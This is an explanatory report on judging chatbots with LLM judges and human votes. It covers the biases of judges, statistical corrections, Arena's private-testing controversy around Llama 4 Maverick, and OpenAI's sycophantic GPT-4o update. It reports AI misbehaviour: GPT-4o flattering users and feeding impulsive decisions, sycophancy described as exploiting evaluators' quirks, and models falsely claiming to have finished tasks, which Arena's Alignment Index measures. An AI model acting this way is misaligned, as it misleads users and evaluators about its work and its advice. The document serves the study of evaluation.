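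A language model judge can also agree with people on most prompts and still get the overall result wrong. Suppose people split evenly between two chatbots, and the judge agrees with them on 90% of prompts. If all its disagreements favour the chatbot that writes longer replies, that chatbot wins 60% of the judge's comparisons, a clear lead where people's ratings show a draw. More prompts wouldn't help, because the error is systematic.

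In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 151 people and three language-model judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rate replies from 25 models on five traits. People agreed only modestly about single replies, with scores between 0.18 and 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But when Contreras averaged the ratings for each model, the judges' averages had a mean correlation of 0.51 with people's, ranging from 0.25 for deference to 0.63 for how guarded a model was.

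Those correlations probably understate the agreement, because each model's human average came from only about 37 ratings and was still noisy. A noisy score's expected correlation with any other measure can be no higher than the square root of its reliability. Guardedness had a reliability of 0.62, so its ceiling was about 0.79, and the judges came fairly close to it. The ceiling for deference was about 0.56, and the judges reached less than half of it.

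The same correction weakens one of the study's more striking results. The judges' ratings of how wordy a model was correlated at 0.87 with its actual word count, and people's ratings at only 0.44. The ceiling for the human ratings was again about 0.56, so noise could account for most of the gap. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that judges simply count words while people assess something subtler.

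Ranking chatbots is a harder test because many have nearly equal average scores. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had five LLM judges rank 22 models on 750 prompts. They compared the results with Arena's ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. When the judges compared every pair of models, tau ranged from 0.33 to 0.51. The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau) ÷ 2, so the judges agreed with Arena on 67% to 76% of pairs.

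Comparing every pair of models takes 173,250 verdicts per judge. Many benchmarks save money by comparing all the models with a single one, called an anchor. Agreement with Arena ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 depending on the anchor, and the choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge. The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, was a particularly bad anchor. It beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those verdicts couldn't be used to compare the others. Anchors from the middle of the ranking worked best.

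Most of the single-anchor rankings closely matched the same judge's all-pairs ranking, with a tau of about 0.9. A judge's rankings therefore generally agreed with each other far better than with the ranking from Arena's voters. Some of the mismatch with Arena may come from the prompts, which were mainly hard technical questions and creative writing, whereas Arena's voters ask about anything. Some may also arise because neighbouring models on Arena are often too close to separate. The test was also limited to five judges, all of them open models. Still, a developer can't rely on an LLM judge to predict where a new chatbot will place on Arena.

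### Deciding when a judge can replace people

Consistency is one of the better arguments for LLM judges. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's scores for individual replies and its direct comparisons agreed on the winner in 97% of first-turn cases, excluding ties. Evaluators can also avoid the rising standards that seem to have made Arena's voters harsher by keeping the same judge and prompt, though they can do this only while the judge model remains available.

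Model judges may also be better than many paid raters at checking facts. People often overlook confident errors, and a hurried rater may skip half the dialogue. A judge given only the dialogue can't verify when the market opens unless it learned this in training. But *Agent-as-a-Judge* describes newer judges that run explicit checks before giving a verdict, which could include looking up the time.

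None of this shows whether a given judge can stand in for people on a given task. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* offers a procedure for deciding:

1. At least three people and the judge rate the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher leaves out one person and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person is closer to the remaining people. If they are equally close, both get credit.
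3. A statistical test shows whether the judge did at least nearly as well as the person.
4. The researcher repeats this for each person. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

"Nearly as well" allows for the judge's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 20 percentage points when the judge is compared with experts, 15 with trained raters and 10 with ordinary online workers. Suppose a judge and an expert are compared on 100 items by how close each is to the other raters. The judge is at least as close as the expert on 80 items, and the expert is at least as close as the judge on 85. The judge did slightly worse, but the five-point gap is significantly smaller than 20, so it succeeds against that expert. A pass therefore means that the judge is good enough given its lower cost, which may not be enough for a study that depends on small differences.

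The researchers tested six models on ten sets of human ratings. At least one model passed with some form of prompt on every set except MT-Bench, which was also the source of the well-known 85% figure. GPT-4o did best on MT-Bench, matching the experts' majority choice on 68% of comparisons with ties counted.

This failure is weaker evidence against LLM judges than it looks, because only about two experts on average had rated each MT-Bench comparison. With one left out, the test usually compared the judge with a single remaining person, whose opinion is a noisy target. The researchers acknowledge that a judge is less likely to pass when people disagree.

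Results also varied between qualities within a set. In ratings of the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, every judge model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the ten qualities. The harder qualities often called for emotional intelligence or an understanding of context, as did the faults that judges missed in *MEDAL*. Adding four examples of human ratings to the prompt helped nearly all the judges, while asking them to reason step by step made results worse in 45% of cases. The judge models date from 2024, and newer ones might well do better.

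### Correcting a judge with a few human ratings

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between people and a judge. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human ratings to correct a large set of machine ones:

Estimate = judge's average on all items + average of (human − judge) on the labelled sample

Suppose a language model judge compares two chatbots on 10,000 prompts and gives the newer one a win rate of 62%. On a separate random sample of 400 prompts, the judge gives it 61% and human raters give it 55%, so the judge overstates the win rate by 6 points. Subtracting those 6 points from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 56%.

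The correction works even if the judge is badly biased, as long as the 400 prompts are drawn at random from the same population as the 10,000. If the evaluator picks easy prompts for people to label, the judge's error on those may differ substantially from its error on the rest.

The gain in precision is smaller than one might hope. The variance of the estimate is approximately:

Variance = variance of (human − judge) ÷ 400 + variance of judge ÷ 10,000

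If people and the judge agree on 80% of the prompts, the variance is 0.1964 ÷ 400 + 0.2356 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.00051. With the 400 human votes alone, it would be 0.2475 ÷ 400, or about 0.00062. Reaching 0.00051 without the judge would take about 480 human votes.

An evaluator can do better by giving the judge less influence. The weighted version starts from the human average and adds only part of the difference between the judge's two averages:

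Estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain version. Here the best value is about 0.58, which gives 55 + 0.58 × (62 − 61) = 55.6%.

| Method | Estimated win rate | Margin of error | Worth in human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 prompts | 62% | ±1.0 | – |
| People alone, 400 prompts | 55% | ±4.9 | 400 |
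| Judge with plain correction | 56% | ±4.4 | about 480 |
| Judge with weighted correction | 55.6% | ±4.0 | about 600 |

The judge alone gives the worst estimate but has by far the smallest margin of error, because the margin doesn't include the judge's bias. The weighted correction saves about 200 human votes. At the ABC-Eval study's speed and $20 an hour, that saves roughly $290, not counting the cost of collecting dialogues.

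The result estimates how the human raters would judge the replies to all 10,000 prompts, not which replies are better. If the raters miss false opening times that the judge catches, the correction removes the judge's advantage in accuracy. For factual questions, the labels should come from people who have looked up the answers.

Evaluators can also correct for a judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents a method based on how often a judge approves good replies and how often it approves bad ones. In the simplest form of the idea, suppose a judge approves 70% of all replies and, in a labelled sample, approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The real share of good replies is then (0.70 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), or about 67%. According to the paper, most evaluations still either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or rely on rules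 of thumb, such as asking the judge several times.

### How much a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it is evaluating, no such correction can cut the number of high-quality labels needed by more than half.

With unlimited judge verdicts, the weighted correction multiplies the value of each human label by:

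Multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge is right about 90% of its answers. A judge that approved every answer without reading it would also be right 90% of the time. If the first judge's mistakes are half wrong approvals and half wrong rejections, ρ is only 0.44, and each label used with the judge is worth about 1.25 labels used without it. In the best case, where the judge never approves a wrong answer, each is worth 1.8.

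The condition matters most for the newest chatbots, which may well be better than any available judge. A judge that is clearly more accurate than the model it evaluates can save more than half of the human ratings. But in experiments, Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings than the limit allows.

The proof is easiest to apply to questions with right and wrong answers. When people choose between two chat replies, neither chatbot has an "accuracy", but the multiplier still shows how good a judge has to be. If the chatbots are evenly matched and the judge errs equally often in both directions, the multiplier depends only on how often the judge agrees with a human vote.

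| Agreement with a human vote | Each vote is worth at most |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 votes |
| 85% | 2.0 votes |
| 90% | 2.8 votes |
| 95% | 5.3 votes |

Human disagreement limits how far down this table a judge can get. On MT-Bench, two people agreed on about 81% of comparisons, excluding ties. If each person sides with the majority about 90% of the time, even a judge that always picks the majority's choice would match individual votes only about 90% of the time. On data like these, such a judge would cut the number of human votes needed by a little under two thirds.

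## What happens when developers optimise for human votes

Correcting an LLM judge with human votes makes sense only if the votes are a good standard, and they may stop being one when developers train chatbots to win them. Voters judge a reply soon after first reading it, so a chatbot can overfit to their votes by getting better at pleasing people on a first reading.

In this kind of training, the model writes several replies to a prompt, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores can come from human ratings or from a second model that predicts those ratings.

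Suppose a developer tries two changes to the chatbot that wrote Reply B, the weekend plan with the wrong opening time. One change makes the chatbot look up the market's hours. The other adds a heading for each day and a line about how brave the woman is to move. The first change wins few extra votes because hardly any voter checks the hours, while every voter sees the headings and the compliment. A developer who keeps the change that wins more votes will keep the second, so the plan will still give the wrong opening time and the woman will arrive at the market two hours early.

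Voters reject replies that ignore the question or make no sense, so tuning a poor chatbot on votes will probably make it more useful. Once the chatbot has few obvious faults left, votes depend more on length, tone and confidence, and optimising for them becomes riskier. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the extreme case, sycophancy, in which a model exploits its evaluators' quirks to look better instead of improving its replies.

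Developers can overfit a model to Arena's votes even when every prompt is new, because visitors can still reward the same habits. Contamination of a fixed test, by contrast, requires the questions to leak.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1417. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, that was above GPT-4o and slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers then found that the model on Arena wasn't the one Meta had released. Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation, with "Experimental" in its name.

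The chat-tuned version ranked second. The released version, which Arena added a few days later, ranked 32nd (The Decoder, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 votes on the chat-tuned version, along with the prompts and replies. In these, the chat-tuned version wrote longer replies with more formatting and plenty of emoticons.

Meta said that it experiments with many versions of its models and had optimised this one for chat. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets. That answers a different accusation, because a developer can tune a chatbot for Arena's voters without a test set.

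In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised for human preference. It said Meta's reading of Arena's rules was not what it expected from developers, and that it was updating its policies to keep evaluations fair and reproducible.

The fall from second to 32nd probably makes the released model look worse than it was. Scores in the ranking are often very close, and The Decoder noted that even the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released version 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time on an index that combines many benchmarks.

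The chat-tuned version may also have been better at conversation. Style control lowered its rank only from second to fifth, so length and formatting probably explain just a small part of the gap between the two versions. Arena's later controls for emojis and tone lowered it further, but nobody has shown how much of its remaining lead came from more useful replies. A developer who chose Maverick because it ranked second would have downloaded a different model from the one Arena ranked.

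Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick to reach the top of Arena. He also said that optimising too much for such rankings had "led us astray", because it hadn't produced the best product, the most use or the best feedback in Meta's own assistant. Zuckerberg had an obvious reason to play down a ranking in which the released model had done badly, but Meta, unlike outsiders, could compare Arena scores with how people used its assistant.

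Yann LeCun, who was leaving as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that different models were used for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

### Twenty-seven private versions

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested many more versions on Arena than the two that became public. They examined records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and used them to count the models developers were testing under disguised names. Meta had 27, Google had 10 and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

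Developers didn't have to publish the scores of these versions on the leaderboard, so a company could test many and release only the one that voters liked best.

Several of the researchers, including both lead authors, work for Cohere, which competes on Arena with its own models. They disclose this in the paper and say they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than its rivals. Their co-authors include researchers at Princeton, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Arena also had an interest in the dispute, because it was defending its own product.

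Arena replied that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It said that large laboratories test more models because they build more, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues counted four for Cohere, all of which they had submitted for the study. Arena's figure includes image models, which may explain some of the difference.

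All developers may have been allowed to test several versions at once, even if some didn't know it. Singh and colleagues did not learn that some companies were doing this until they contacted Arena in November 2024. Arena promised in reply that a future policy would explicitly say that all developers may do so, which suggests that the existing policy didn't make this clear.

Arena also said it had always published results only for publicly available models. That is hard to reconcile with its ranking the chat-tuned Maverick second, unless this was the rule that Meta had interpreted differently.

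### The best of 27 equal models

With equal access, luck would still inflate the best of many Arena scores, as it did for the 20 chatbot versions tested on one benchmark. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions that voters like equally well, and each score has a standard error of 5 points, so it typically misses the true value by about that much. Gemini 4 Carbon's score in November 2026, based on about 4,300 votes, had a margin of ±10 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 5 points.

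If the errors are independent and follow a normal curve, the highest of the 27 scores will be too high by, on average:

Expected excess = c × standard error

Here c is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 draws, c is about 2.0, so the winner looks about 10 points better than it is.

| Equal versions tested | c | Average excess, in points |
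|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 |

Ten points add only about 1.4 percentage points to a model's expected share of votes against an equal opponent. But they matter near the top of the ranking, where first and second place were seven points apart in November 2026.

Arena's own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the last row of the table. It added that the gain fades as new votes arrive, which is correct. Fresh votes have no reason to share the winner's earlier luck, so if Arena keeps the old votes in the calculation, the excess shrinks in proportion:

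Remaining excess = original excess × old votes ÷ (old votes + new votes)

If a model starts with 4,000 votes and a 10-point excess, the excess falls to 5 points by 8,000 total votes and to 1 point by 40,000. The excess is therefore largest just after release, when the press and potential customers pay most attention to the model's rank.

In response to the paper, Arena said it would mark a new score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and keep the label until the model received 2,000 fresh votes after release. This helps, but a model chosen based on 2,000 votes would still have half its excess when the label came off. A developer who tested exactly 10 versions would get no label, although the excess for 10 is nearly 8 points in the table.

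Singh and colleagues tried to demonstrate the effect on Arena itself. They submitted the same image model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena that the entries were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlap, so the result doesn't show that identical models get substantially different scores.

Both sides have a point. The 17-point gap is well within its margin of error of about 30 points. But a gap between identical models can only be noise, and a developer exploits that noise by publishing the higher score. With standard errors of about 11 points, as here, choosing the higher-scoring of two identical entries adds about 6 points on average.

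### When the versions really differ

The 27 versions of a real chatbot would not be equal, and real differences last. Suppose their true Arena scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, while the standard error is still 5. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 5²), or about 20.6, so the winner's measured score is about 41 points above the average version's. On average, only a small part of that is luck:

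Luck = 2.0 × 5² ÷ 20.6 ≈ 2.4 points

The other 39 points are a real advantage with Arena's voters and would remain however many new votes were collected. Arena sees this as a point in favour of private testing, since a good evaluation should help developers find their best model. That is fair if the version Arena's voters like best also serves users best, but the case of Maverick shows why a developer might doubt that it does.

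The size of this lasting gain depends on how much the versions vary, which outsiders don't know. The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* can't determine it. The paper reports in one passage that testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. Arena pointed out that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation themselves, so the simulation can't be used to estimate the size of the gain on Arena.

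The researchers' second real test is more informative. They entered two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is just larger than its margin of error, so the difference is probably real, though it could easily be much smaller than 38 points. Cohere had considered both versions good enough to release.

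### Who gets the prompts

Testing many versions also gives a developer more of Arena's data. When Arena sends a visitor's prompt to a model running on its developer's servers, the developer can keep the prompt. Developers whose models run elsewhere can request only 20% of the data involving their models. In a trial by Cohere, testing three versions instead of one raised its share of the prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%.

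Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from how often its models appeared in comparisons. Google received about 19.2% and OpenAI about 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Arena objected that the researchers had put open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The dispute is largely about which models count as open. The researchers gave 8.9% for "fully open-source" models and counted models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download, separately. The two groups together make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

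On the busiest days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors enjoy the site more that way. This policy is reasonable for a free website, but it gives the most data to the companies that are already ahead.

The researchers also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The prompts on the site change over time. The share in languages other than English, for example, rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at other languages but left the site early keeps a score based mostly on English prompts. In a simulation with four invented models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed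 the final order. The simulation doesn't measure how much withdrawals have distorted Arena's actual ranking. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

Last month's prompts are useful to a developer because some of them come up again. Of the prompts that Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies. The other 91% also show developers what subjects and formats Arena's visitors tend to ask for.

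### Training on Arena's data

To measure how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model. Each training run was the same length, but 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples came from Arena. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and tasks in several languages.

They tested the three models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that Arena's users had written. GPT-4o, acting as an LLM judge, compared each model's replies with those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering school and university subjects.

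| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. An LLM judged the replies, but if Arena's voters had produced the same win rates, the gain would be worth about 200 points on the leaderboard. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with no human votes, so the experiment doesn't support any claim about scores on Arena itself.

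The researchers chose ArenaHard because its model rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a test can rank ordinary models correctly and still overstate the progress of a model trained on very similar prompts. Training on Arena's data may also have trained the model to write in a style that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do.

Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting. The scores show that the model gained no general knowledge, but multiple-choice questions don't measure whether it became better at chat. Arena's data contain requests from real users, and a model trained on them may well learn to answer such requests better. Human raters could test this by comparing the three models on new requests from people who don't use Arena. If the 70% model won there too, much of its gain would be real. If it won only on Arena's prompts, that would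 be much better evidence of overfitting than the MMLU scores.

The experiment therefore shows that Arena's data can help a developer do well on Arena-like prompts. It doesn't show how much any company has raised its Arena score this way, or that the resulting chatbots are worse for users.

A chatbot can gain votes without improving. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) find in *Leaderboard Hacking* that people can manipulate vote-based rankings.

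### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case of user approval misleading a developer occurred in ChatGPT, not on Arena. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models at the time. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the update put too much weight on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which followed on 2 May 2025, describes the update's training and the decision to release it.

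OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A new signal can reverse what training rewards. Suppose the woman who is moving tells the chatbot she wants to spend all her savings on opening a café in her new town. One reply calls the idea brilliant, and the other asks about rent and customers. The figures below are invented scores out of 10.

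| | Main signal | User ratings | Total with 20% weight on user ratings | Total with 40% weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Brilliant idea" | 4 | 9 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Questions about rent and customers | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 5.6 |

With a 20% weight on user ratings, training favours the reply that asks questions. Once the weight passes one third, training favours the reply that offers praise, even though each signal's scores for the two replies stay the same. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it actually gives each signal.

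Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of chat quality and other abilities, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, choices and use of ChatGPT with those of other users. These A/B tests suggested that people liked the update.

The warning came from a few of the experienced staff who talk to each new OpenAI model before launch, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

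OpenAI had to weigh favourable numbers against a vague sense of unease about the update, and it released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. It later called this decision "the wrong call". By the Sunday after the release, early use and feedback had shown that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the old version on Monday.

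Users' quick ratings helped cause the mistake, but expert testers had already noticed something wrong, and wider use exposed the problem within days. The users in the A/B tests may have reported their reactions accurately. Praise for the café plan is pleasant to read, and the woman would discover the plan's flaws only after she had spent the money.

OpenAI promised several changes:

- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the release process.
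- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even if the A/B tests looked good.
- Testers' judgements would count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give detailed feedback.
- The company would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That addresses the cause more directly than another test before launch, but it requires waiting to see whether users stay satisfied.

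The evidence comes from OpenAI, which published no figures for the ratings or the A/B tests and called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, so the effect of the thumbs-up signal alone is unknown. OpenAI also did not say how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If that happens with most updates, their unease before this one was a weaker warning than it seems in hindsight.

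### Paid by the companies it ranks

Arena now sells evaluations to some of the companies on its leaderboard. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service for model developers and other businesses. Customers get a detailed analysis of how a model performs with Arena's users, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they also get samples of the underlying feedback so they can check the results.

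Arena's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had passed $30 million by the time it raised money in January 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported $100 million in June. Customers pay for what they use, and Arena's chief executive has acknowledged that this income is not recurring, so it could fall quickly if a few large laboratories ordered fewer evaluations. In October, Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January.

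Arena has a clear conflict of interest, as the title of TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* indicates. Arena responds by claiming "structural neutrality". *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (杨, 2026) reports the company's argument that fixed benchmarks stop working once models adapt to them, and that the industry needs a neutral third party to measure how models perform for real users.

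The blind vote supports part of that answer. Visitors don't know which models they are comparing, so a developer can't buy their preference by paying Arena. But Arena's staff still decide how often each model appears, when to retire it, which votes to discard and which features to control for. Small changes to any of these could change the order of models whose scores are a few points apart. None of the evidence here shows that Arena has favoured a paying customer, but a company that depends on its customers' goodwill has a reason to avoid decisions they would dislike.

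Paid feedback could widen the differences in access that Singh and colleagues criticised. A sample large enough to check a score may also help a developer learn what Arena's voters like. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing the number of private tests and the scores of every version, which would let outsiders see how much a developer's choice among versions had affected a rank. On disclosure, Arena's 2025 plans included only the provisional label.

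Arena has also begun to measure things that a quick vote can miss. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) describes a move from human preference towards factuality and the ability to carry out tasks. According to AI Engineer, Arena's Agent Mode tests models on jobs with many steps and measures how often they finish the job and how often they make things up.

In October 2026, Arena added an Alignment Index, which ranks models partly on three kinds of misbehaviour: taking an action nobody asked for, attributing a statement or fact to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished a task when they hadn't. A voter might easily reward a false claim of success, because it reads just like a true one.

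If a user asked a chatbot to book a table at a café, an evaluator could check whether the café had the booking, and a confident tone wouldn't affect the result. A developer could still overfit to such a test by training the chatbot on similar bookings.
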